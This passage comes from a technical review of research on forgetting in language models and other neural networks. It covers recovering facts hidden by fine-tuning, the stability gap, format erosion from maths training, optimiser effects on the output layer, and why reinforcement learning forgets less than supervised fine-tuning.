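The small model needs all three ingredients to reproduce the curve. As the keys share less structure, the collapse slows until it is only gradual forgetting. Forgetting is also only gradual when the new answers come from both halves. Without normalization, the old facts collapse and never return, because the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to pull the shift back.

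Palit and colleagues also removed the shift directly in the full transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in scores across group A's facts and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. Accuracy at the lowest point of the collapse rose from 53% to 99%, and only the slow decline remained.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent lasting loss. When the researchers removed the shared part of the small model's update at every training step, the collapse disappeared and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. Over a long series of updates, lasting loss may therefore matter more than the drop at the start of each one.

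The timing also fits the explanation. The attention-only transformer reached its lowest point anywhere between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but it had always learned 36–44% of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

These networks were small, and the researchers had designed the data to produce the effect. They next fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, and tracked 422 real facts that it could recall or nearly recall. It answered 87% correctly at the start. Some runs taught it about invented people whose employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages were random. Others taught it the manufacturers of real products. No new answer began with the same token as a tracked old answer.

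Here the old facts appear in many different kinds of sentence, so there is no obvious set of representations to average. Palit and colleagues acted on the weights instead. For each of 112 weight matrices, they calculated the total change since the start of fine-tuning, $\Delta W$, and subtracted its largest component:

$$W \;\leftarrow\; W - \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

Here $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the output and input directions along which $\Delta W$ is strongest, and $\sigma_1$ is its strength there. If all the new facts change the weights in one shared way, most of that shared change should lie in this component. The component held about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

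| New facts | Step | Old facts, before removal | Old facts, after removal | New facts, before removal | New facts, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Subtracting the largest component restored most of the old facts in every case, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. So the model still stored most of the forgotten facts but could not retrieve them.

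When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered during ordinary training, as in the small networks. When the new facts were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned all of them. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict its manufacturer, as a car model helps predict the carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training doesn't remove it. If they are right, the regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep old ones inaccessible. But the two sets of new facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. They expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data than in their small model.

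Palit and colleagues' method also resembles one that failed for Zheng and colleagues, who removed the average direction of the early weight changes from the gradient and reached only 13%. Zheng and colleagues averaged the direction over ten training runs, whose directions agreed only loosely (mean cosine similarity 0.4). Palit and colleagues took the direction from the run they were repairing, after the damage had occurred.

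### What different tests can prove

A single test score cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Someone who tested the transformer at step 30 would have concluded that it had lost almost half of the facts about group A, but it recalled 93% of them a little later. More frequent testing would reveal this rebound, but in the product experiment recall did not rebound, even though the model still held most of the old facts.

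The simplest further test is to change the prompt. Palit and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt restored abilities that language models seemed to have lost. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a correct answer proves that the model still holds the knowledge, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away and the model couldn't easily guess it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because another prompt might work.

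Brief retraining can recover knowledge that no prompt brings out. For this to prove that the knowledge survived, the retraining data must contain no information about the test answers, as when a model is retrained on one half of the old people and tested on the other. Fast relearning of the tested facts, which some of the early networks showed, is weaker evidence, because the model might not have been able to produce the answers from whatever trace it still held. If retraining doesn't recover the facts, they may already have been lost, or the retraining may have damaged them.

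Interventions on the weights or scores can also show what caused the loss. If subtracting one component restores the answers and subtracting a random one does not, that component was hiding them. However, the calculation uses the original weights, so subtracting the entire change would bring back the original model, with all its old facts and none of the new ones. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited model with earlier versions that knew equally many new facts. When both knew 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the earlier version recalled 73%, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

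None of these tests can prove that a fact is completely gone, because a fact that a test misses may still be stored in the model. A user who asks an ordinary question gets a wrong answer either way, so whether the fact is lost or only inaccessible matters mainly to a developer who must choose between restoring access to it and teaching it again.

### The stability gap

Temporary forgetting also occurs in models that keep training on their old tasks. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) discovered it in image classifiers by testing them after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. When a new task began, accuracy on earlier ones dropped sharply and then partly or fully recovered. They called this drop the stability gap.

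To measure the worst moments, they took the lowest accuracy each earlier task had reached since the model learned it and averaged these minimums. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, with a row for every test,

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\,\min_{n}\, R_{n,i},$$

where $n$ runs over all tests after the model finished task $i$. A classifier that learned 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks, with replay, ended with an average accuracy of 32.9%. Its average minimum was 0.5%, so almost every earlier task had been close to zero at some point. With a test only every 1,000 steps, the measured minimum was 3.6%.

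The gap between final and minimum accuracy grows when tasks are less alike. On three sets of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last, increasing the rotation per task from 10° to 80° lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 points but lowered average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the near-zero gradient of a task that the model has just learned. Replayed examples therefore hardly influence the first training steps on a new task, and the model has to relearn what those steps damage. Penalties on changing the weights have the same weakness because they have no effect until the weights have moved.

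More replay does not close the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) found a severe drop in performance on the old task even with the ideal loss, which covers all the old and new data. *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (van de Ven, 2026) adds that the drop is avoidable in principle. For an image classifier, performance on the old task stays intact along a straight line from the old weights to weights that solve both tasks, but gradient descent follows a different path.

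The same gap appears in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed how the agents' inputs encoded the cart's state. Although the agents could still practise every earlier version, performance dropped sharply but temporarily after at least one change with each of the four training algorithms. For two algorithms, performance stayed steady on average along the straight line between the weights before and after a change. For the other two, it also fell along that line, so a straight path that avoids the drop does not always exist.

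The stability gap and the collapse of group A both begin with a sharp drop early in new training. In the stability gap, the model keeps seeing old examples and may learn them again, so its recovery doesn't show that the knowledge survived. But the facts about group A returned without any old examples, so relearning cannot explain their recovery.

Nobody designed the stability gap into these networks, and people might have one too. Volunteers in Barnes and Underwood's 1959 experiment forgot the first list gradually, but they did not keep practising it, so the result doesn't settle the question. Van de Ven outlines a more direct test, in which people learn one task, then practise it alongside a second, and take tests on the first throughout. In March 2026 he still listed the question as open. In November, researchers in Groningen and Leuven took it up in an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.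 They hope that this kind of forgetting in artificial networks can help explain how the human brain learns, according to Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026). The university gives the example of a student who keeps taking French lessons while starting Spanish. A stability gap would mean that the student's French gets worse for a while despite the lessons.

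## How training on maths problems wears down quiz answering

A model can keep its knowledge but stop giving it in the format users ask for. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, using two tasks whose replies should start with different tokens. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written-out solutions, favours replies that open with reasoning, such as "To solve this". The prompt for MMLU's multiple-choice questions told the model to return only A, B, C or D.

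Qwen3-4B followed this instruction on 86% of the quiz questions before fine-tuning on GSM8K and on none of them afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 92% to 48%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B barely changed, from 75% to 73%.

A single set of weights could write out solutions to maths problems and answer quiz questions with a letter, because the prompts are easy to tell apart. The two tasks therefore do not contradict each other in the way that Störk's distortion floor requires. They conflict because training on one kind of prompt also changes the replies to the other.

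A larger experiment used 50,000 problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, whose solutions put the final answer in a box. The table shows results on the same quiz before and after one pass through this data. An answer counts as correct if a program could extract the right letter from the reply, however long it was.

| Model | Stage | Replies that break the instruction | Total probability on A to D | Correct answers |
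|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before | 20.5% | 0.954 | 54.5% |
| | After | 99.9% | 0.201 | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 11.4% | 0.981 | 69.4% |
| | After | 63.7% | 0.399 | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before | 59.9% | 0.962 | 55.4% |
| | After | 88.1% | 0.371 | 52.2% |

After training, the models answered the quiz questions as if they were maths problems. Before training, at most 4% of replies were longer than 200 characters. After training, 37% to 76% were, and many replies ended with a boxed answer, which the quiz did not require.

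### Total probability on the four letters

The fourth column of the table is the measure that Ren and colleagues use to track this loss. For a quiz prompt $s$, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as the first token of its reply:

$$P(A\ldots D) = \sum_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(c \mid s).$$

MMLU is usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters and taking the highest as the model's answer. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05, and after maths training gives them 0.28, 0.06, 0.032 and 0.02. A is the most probable letter both times, so the score stays the same, although the four letters' total probability has fallen from 0.98 to 0.39. Under this scoring, Qwen3-4B lost less than one point (70.7% to 69.9%).

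Counting the replies that break the instruction has the opposite weakness. A model that always outputs its most probable token gives a letter until some other token becomes more probable, so a gradual shift in probability can look like a collapse. The count also can't rise once every reply breaks the instruction, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had reached that point at the standard learning rate. When the researchers multiplied the rate by two and by five, the total probability still fell, from 0.201 to 0.156 and 0.118.

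The measure does not show whether the model favours the right letter, so it cannot replace accuracy. At the highest learning rate, the share of correct answers also fell to 35.7%, so the model had lost more than a habit of answering briefly.

### How training on one token changes another

To explain the shift, Ren and colleagues calculate how one gradient step on one token changes the probability of another. They build on *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), which did this for whole examples.

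Let $u$ be the token the model trains on and $o$ the token whose probability we observe. Each has a context $s$ (the text before it) and a target $y$ (the token itself). With $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the step size, a small step changes the log-probability of $y_o$ by

$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_o \mid s_o),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_u \mid s_u) \big\rangle .$$

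This is the familiar test of whether two gradients agree, applied to single tokens. Separating the model's last layer from the rest helps show why they agree or disagree. The earlier layers turn the context into a hidden state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. The readout $w$, a matrix with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, turns $h$ into scores $z = wh$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $\pi$.

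The gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid s)$ with respect to the scores is

$$g = e_y - \pi(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Ren and colleagues call $g$ the token force. It is positive for the target, whose score should rise, and negative for every other token, in proportion to its probability.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the readout is $g h^\top$, and the gradient that reaches the hidden state is $w^\top g$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to all the weights below the readout. Then

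$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\Big[(g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + (w^\top g_o)^\top J_o J_u^\top (w^\top g_u)\Big].$$

The first term comes from changing the readout and the second from changing everything below it. Computing $J$ for a large model is expensive, so the researchers simplify the second term. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. They keep only the direct path through this total, ignoring how one block's output affects later blocks, and treat each block as a linear map. The product $J_oJ_u^\top$ then reduces to a single number,

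$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} h_{\ell,o}\cdot h_{\ell,u} + \kappa,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the normalized hidden state entering block $\ell$, $L$ is the number of blocks, and $\kappa$ counts matching tokens in the two contexts. The result has two channels:

$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \underbrace{\eta\,(g_o\cdot g_u)(h_o\cdot h_u)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(w^\top g_o)\cdot(w^\top g_u)\,S}_{\text{through the readout}} .$$

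The direct channel works only when the two forces act on the same tokens, while the readout channel also connects different tokens if their rows in $w$ are similar. Hidden states of unrelated texts usually have positive inner products, so whether a training step helps or harms depends mostly on the forces. The hidden states determine the size of the effect.

A test with translated questions gives evidence for the second channel. Ren and colleagues used the formula to match English MMLU questions with their translations into four languages. The translations share few output tokens with the originals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the formula found 49% of the translations using the direct channel alone and 62.5% using both channels.

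### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary consists of A, B, "To" and "First". On a quiz question whose answer is A, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01. The force is

$$g_o = (0.10,\; -0.04,\; -0.05,\; -0.01).$$

The model now trains on a maths solution that begins with "To". Its probabilities there are 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, so

$$g_u = (-0.10,\; -0.10,\; 0.40,\; -0.20), \qquad g_o\cdot g_u = -0.010 + 0.004 - 0.020 + 0.002 = -0.024 .$$

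The largest contribution comes from the token "To", which the maths step pushes up but which must stay low for the quiz answer to stay likely. If $\eta\,(h_o\cdot h_u)$ is 0.05, the direct channel lowers the log-probability of A by 0.0012, so A's probability falls from 0.900 to 0.899.

If the solution instead begins with "First", and the model gives "To" 0.20 and "First" 0.60, the force becomes $(-0.10, -0.10, -0.20, 0.40)$. The direct overlap is now exactly zero. But suppose every row of the readout has length one, the rows for "To" and "First" have an inner product of 0.5, and all other pairs are perpendicular. The output part of the readout channel is then

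$$(w^\top g_o)\cdot(w^\top g_u) = 0.5\,\big[(-0.05)(0.40) + (-0.01)(-0.20)\big] = -0.009 .$$

Training on "First" also raises "To" because their rows are similar, and this takes probability away from A.

### Collision and erosion

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such effects lead to forgetting. In a collision, one or a few updates have strong negative effects on an existing prediction. In erosion, many updates have weak negative effects that add up because they favour the same competing reply. (This is a narrower use of the word than in the work on invented people by Palit and colleagues, where erosion was the slow loss left after a collapse had reversed.)

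The maths step with "To" is typical of erosion. If the forces stayed constant, 1,000 such steps would lower the log-probability of A by 1.2 and its probability from 0.90 to 0.27. But as "To" gains probability on the quiz, its component of $g_o$ grows and each step does more damage. This is also why the damage from aligned updates in the linear model grows with the square of their number. Meanwhile, $g_u$ shrinks as the model learns how maths solutions begin.

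For a collision, suppose the next token in some training text is "First", but the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and the other three tokens 0.01 each. The force is $(-0.97, -0.01, -0.01, 0.99)$, and its overlap with $g_o$ is −0.106, more than four times as large as that of the ordinary maths step. But 100 collisions of this size would do less than half the damage of 1,000 ordinary steps.

### Masking tokens by their energy

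Because a collision requires a large force, a developer can look for it in the new data alone. Ren and colleagues define the energy of a training token as the squared length of its force:

$$E_u = \|g_u\|^2 = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_u \mid s_u) + \sum_j \pi(j \mid s_u)^2 .$$

Energy is close to 0 when the model already predicts the target and close to 2 when it is almost certain of something else. The ordinary step in the example has an energy of 0.22 and the collision 1.92. To see what a high value implies, let $q$ be the total probability of all the wrong tokens and $m$ that of the most likely one. Then

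$$E_u = q^2 + \sum_{j\neq y_u}\pi(j\mid s_u)^2 \le q^2 + mq \le 1 + m .$$

An energy above 1.8 therefore means that the model gave a single wrong token a probability of more than 0.8.

Diao, Yang and colleagues had already targeted similar tokens, which they call confident conflicts, in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026). For example, a training text might say "truncated icosahedron" where the model assigns nearly all the probability to "ball". When they left out tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both the target's probability and the model's uncertainty, general abilities hardly declined. Their full method multiplies each token's loss by the model's uncertainty. For Qwen3-4B, it reduced the average drop in score on three general tests from 4.6 points to 1.0. Confident conflicts are rare in text the model generates, which may be one of several reasons why reinforcement learning causes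 less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Ren and colleagues masked tokens above three energy thresholds, leaving those tokens out of the loss. The table shows the results on OpenMathInstruct-2, with maths measured by GSM8K accuracy.

| | Before training | No masking | Above 1.8 | Above 1.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths | 68.5% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
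| Qwen2.5-1.5B: $P(A\ldots D)$ | 0.954 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B: maths | 85.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-4B: $P(A\ldots D)$ | 0.981 | 0.399 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.521 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: maths | 62.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B: $P(A\ldots D)$ | 0.962 | 0.371 | 0.455 | 0.506 | 0.847 |

Masking at 1.8 or 1.5 lowered maths accuracy by at most 2.6 points but restored little of the probability on the letters. Masking at 1.0 restored most of that probability in Llama-3.2-3B, but the model learned no maths. This threshold also removes many ordinary tokens. For example, the energy is above 1 when the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.5 and the target 0.1. Learning a new way to solve problems requires many such tokens.

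Masking does not prevent erosion because the ordinary maths step, with an energy of 0.22, would get through at every threshold, as would the thousand steps like it.

The evidence that masking prevents collisions is weaker. At the standard learning rate, masking had mixed effects on general tests. Qwen3-4B's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.2% to 69.9% without masking, to 72.6% with a masking threshold of 1.8 and to 68.6% with a threshold of 1.5. The benefit of controlling high-energy tokens grew with the learning rate. On MMLU, the advantage of Diao and colleagues' method over plain training rose from about zero to 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B when the rate was five times higher. But a higher rate enlarges every update, so Ren and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

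### Separating the answer formats

If maths training erodes quiz answering because the maths and quiz prompts repeatedly overlap, making the prompts less alike should reduce the erosion. The quiz prompts use the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". In one run, Ren and colleagues labelled the maths data "Problem:" and "Result:" instead, without changing the problems or solutions.

| Model | Maths labels | Quiz replies that break the instruction | $P(A\ldots D)$ with "Question/Answer" | $P(A\ldots D)$ with "Problem/Result" | Maths |
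|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.283 | 70.2% |
| | Problem/Result | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.163 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 63.7% | 0.399 | 0.388 | 89.2% |
| | Problem/Result | 31.5% | 0.588 | 0.201 | 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 88.1% | 0.371 | 0.351 | 76.8% |
| | Problem/Result | 42.5% | 0.743 | 0.011 | 76.9% |

The models learned maths equally well, and two of them followed the quiz instruction at least about twice as often. The third column refers to quiz prompts with the usual labels. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept more probability on the letters but still broke the instruction almost every time.

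These models had already been through instruction training in unknown formats, so Ren and colleagues ran a cleaner test on base models. They first taught the models to answer the quiz with a bare letter in one format, then trained them on GSM8K in either the same format or the other one. When both tasks used "Question/Answer", the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B followed the instruction fell from nearly 100% to 45%, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 69%. When the maths used "Problem/Result", both stayed above 99%.

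The loss had moved to the other format. When the researchers labelled the quiz questions with "Problem/Result", Qwen3-4B followed the instruction only 13% of the time. A developer can therefore protect the format people use, but only by knowing it in advance and keeping it out of the new training data. If users write questions in many different ways, there may be no unused format to move the loss to.

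Changing the labels weakened both channels. It reduced the direct overlap of the forces, and it weakened the readout channel by making the hidden states of maths and quiz prompts less similar.

### Limits of the first-order formula

For a single update, the gradient product closely predicts the measured change in log-probability. Most of the formula's error comes from simplifying the path through the blocks. At the start of fine-tuning, this approximation gets the size of an effect roughly right but often gets its sign wrong. In one representative test, its rank correlation with the exact gradient product was 0.88 for absolute values and close to zero for signed ones. After about 100 updates, less than 1% of the run, the approximation had the right sign for roughly 70% of token pairs and about 90% of the pairs with the largest effects. Ren and colleagues do not know why such brief training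 helps so much. Developers need the sign to predict whether an update will do harm, so the formula is least reliable at the start of fine-tuning, when that prediction would be most useful.

The formula also describes only one update, whereas quiz answering wears down over thousands. In O'Neill's experiment, the gradient predicted the effect of the next update well but not the forgetting over the whole sequence. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolate from single steps and use experiments to check the result. The format experiments test a prediction about whole training runs, so they support the explanation.

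The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but all the experiments used AdamW, a standard optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Ren and colleagues show that both channels still exist under AdamW, though their relative strengths and the sign of the total can change. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) find that these per-weight step sizes are a major cause of forgetting.

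### Tokens that the new data never uses

Han and colleagues mostly studied language models that continued pretraining on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting as the average rise in prediction loss on English and code. To locate it, they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time and recorded how much the forgetting decreased.

Much of the forgetting came from changes to the readout matrix $w$, whose rows are also called output embeddings. In five stable settings, freezing the weights in this matrix with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. These weights mostly belong to tokens that are rare in the new text. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the rest of the model removed less than 3% of the forgetting.

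The token force on any incorrect token $t$ is $-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives it. An English word that never appears in the Korean text is never correct, so every step pushes its score down. These pushes are tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but they nearly always point the same way.

In plain gradient descent, tiny gradients would cause tiny changes. Leaving out weight decay, AdamW instead changes each weight by

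$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\sqrt{v}$ measures their typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. If the gradient is always $10^{-7}$, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both $10^{-7}$ and the weight moves by about $0.9\eta$. A weight whose gradient is always a thousand times larger moves by about $\eta$, hardly any further.

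Han and colleagues therefore raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer only. The weight with the small gradient now moves by $0.001\eta$, while the one with the larger gradient still moves by $0.5\eta$. The change needs no old data or extra computation. Across seven stable settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion weights, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting. An eighth model, with 160 million weights, broke down at its best learning rate, so they excluded it.

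The lower end of the range is somewhat optimistic. It rests on three runs or fewer for each setting. When the researchers ran the 410-million-weight model six times, two runs went badly, the reduction fell from 43.8% to 32.7%, and the model learned 7% less Korean.

The correction has to happen during training. When Han and colleagues subtracted the shared movement of the unused rows afterwards, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, whereas Palit and colleagues had restored most old facts by removing one direction from each weight change. Han and colleagues found that other changes in the output rows had partly compensated for the shared movement, so subtracting it afterwards leaves those changes with nothing to offset. They also edited only the output layer, rather than matrices throughout the model.

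LoRA gives little protection against forgetting if developers also train the output layer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, unfreezing that layer under LoRA increased forgetting 23-fold, and raising $\epsilon$ removed 91% of that.

### Whether the two accounts agree

Both accounts describe small pushes that add up because they point in the same direction, so the drift Han and colleagues found resembles erosion more than collision. Masking by energy would miss this drift, because each unused token adds only $p_t^2$ to the energy. The accounts differ on how much the optimiser matters. Ren and colleagues see AdamW as changing the strength of effects that plain gradient descent would also have. Han and colleagues show that this change can determine where much of the forgetting happens.

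The remedies suit different kinds of new data. Han and colleagues measure the share of correct tokens in old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. With the Pythia tokenizer, this share was 63% for Korean, 56% for code and 34% for maths. Within each model, forgetting was lowest for maths, higher for code and highest for Korean. Raising $\epsilon$ still removed 25% to 68% of the forgetting for maths, but that forgetting was only 0.03 to 0.06 in prediction loss, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for Korean.

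When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary, raising $\epsilon$ in the output layer removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting they could locate was in the layers below. Raising $\epsilon$ in those layers removed about a third of the forgetting in two models, but one of them learned 6.7% less. Worked maths solutions in English are probably closer to this case than to Korean text, so the optimiser change might do little for quiz answers. Neither group tested its effect on $P(A\ldots D)$.

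### Plasticity loss through the output layer

Long training can also cause plasticity loss, a decline in the ability to learn new things, even if the model forgets nothing. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in repeated cycles. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The smallest models learned it more slowly after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights slowed only after the seventh. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

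Ren and colleagues suggest that the readout is partly responsible. Every learning signal passes through it as $w^\top g$ on its way to the layers below, so they measure the average share of the signal that gets through for a task $D$:

$$R_D = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}\left[\frac{\|w^\top g_u\|^2}{\|g_u\|^2}\right].$$

During training on about 100 million tokens of medical research text, $R_D$ fell for maths, coding and general questions, and the model learned these tasks more slowly. Neither $R_D$ nor learning speed changed much for medical text. Restoring the original readout before training on the new task recovered part of the lost learning speed, and it helped most where $R_D$ had fallen furthest (rank correlation 0.83).

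A weaker signal does not necessarily impair learning. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, report that the output layer removes 95% to 99% of the gradient's size even in normal training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, restricted the signal further while leaving the model's predictions and the output layer's updates unchanged. Those experiments did not establish that the normal restriction is harmful. The reset experiment is therefore better evidence of the output layer's role in plasticity loss than the size of the signal is. The reset recovered only part of the loss, so other layers must contribute too.

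## Forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Two versions of a model can score the same on a new task yet differ widely in how much they have forgotten. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that the training method accounts for much of the difference: reinforcement learning left old skills nearly intact, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) degraded them.

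They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, and the robot-control model OpenVLA on picking up a can. For the language models, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the answers used in supervised fine-tuning. They measured forgetting as the drop in score on six general tests for the language models, and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

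A cautious training run may forget less simply because it learns less. To account for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), varying settings such as the learning rate. They kept only the runs within two points of the best trade-off between new and old tasks, then compared the methods at equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning led to less forgetting in all four cases. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. On the chemistry questions, SFT had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

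### Two policies with the same score

A policy is the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. In this made-up example, a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The last column is the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the new policy $\pi$, $\sum \pi_0 \log(\pi_0/\pi)$.

| Policy | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Score | KL divergence |
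|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 |
| P | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.64 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 96% | 2.65 |

Models P and Q score equally well, but Q is about four times as far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning tends towards P. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 50 are A and 10 are B, and since both earn the same reward, training doesn't push the model to replace A with B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match written answers, so if the person writing them always chooses B, the model ends up near Q.

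The closest policy that is always right has a simple form. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $p$ the starting policy. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, the starting policy with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. Here that means A with probability 5/6 and B with 1/6. (The KL divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one in the table, which would be infinite for any policy that never answers C.)

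Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning, converges to the closest perfect policy, but only for a class of models that does not generally include neural networks. Ordinary gradient steps can miss that policy. In the example, they would at first raise A's score five times as fast as B's, because the model samples A five times as often. The trained model would then favour A even more than P does, but would still be much closer to the starting model than Q is.

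Unlike SFT, GRPO also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, the researchers tried two other methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. The other used right and wrong answers from outside sources and behaved like SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

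### A distance measured on the new task

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to sort pictures of clothes and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 500 images of each kind. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. One SFT version labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1.

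Whichever method had trained the network, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model on the digit task. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the same kind of curve explained 71% in the language-model experiments. In the small network, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%.

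The researchers also calculated the perfect labelling closest to the network's original predictions and used it for SFT. Trained this way, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so reduced forgetting does not require reinforcement learning.

It is surprising that this works, because the measurement includes no old data. The linear models showed that forgetting can equal the KL divergence on the old task's data, but in principle a network could completely change its output for digits without changing its output for clothes. The small network even received an extra input indicating which kind of picture it was given.

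A link can still arise when both tasks use the same weights, because larger changes on one task are then likely to disturb the other. In the small network, training steps that caused more KL change on digits also tended to point more directly towards higher loss on clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism. Their 96% figure comes from one network, one new task and one old task, so it does not show that a given KL divergence corresponds to the same amount of forgetting elsewhere.

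### A correlation of 0.52

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a number puzzle. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one on answers from a 70-billion-weight model and the other on correct answers from the initial model. The table shows forgetting in their two smallest models, measured as the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

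| New task | Training | Llama 1B: KL | Llama 1B: forgetting | Qwen 1.5B: KL | Qwen 1.5B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
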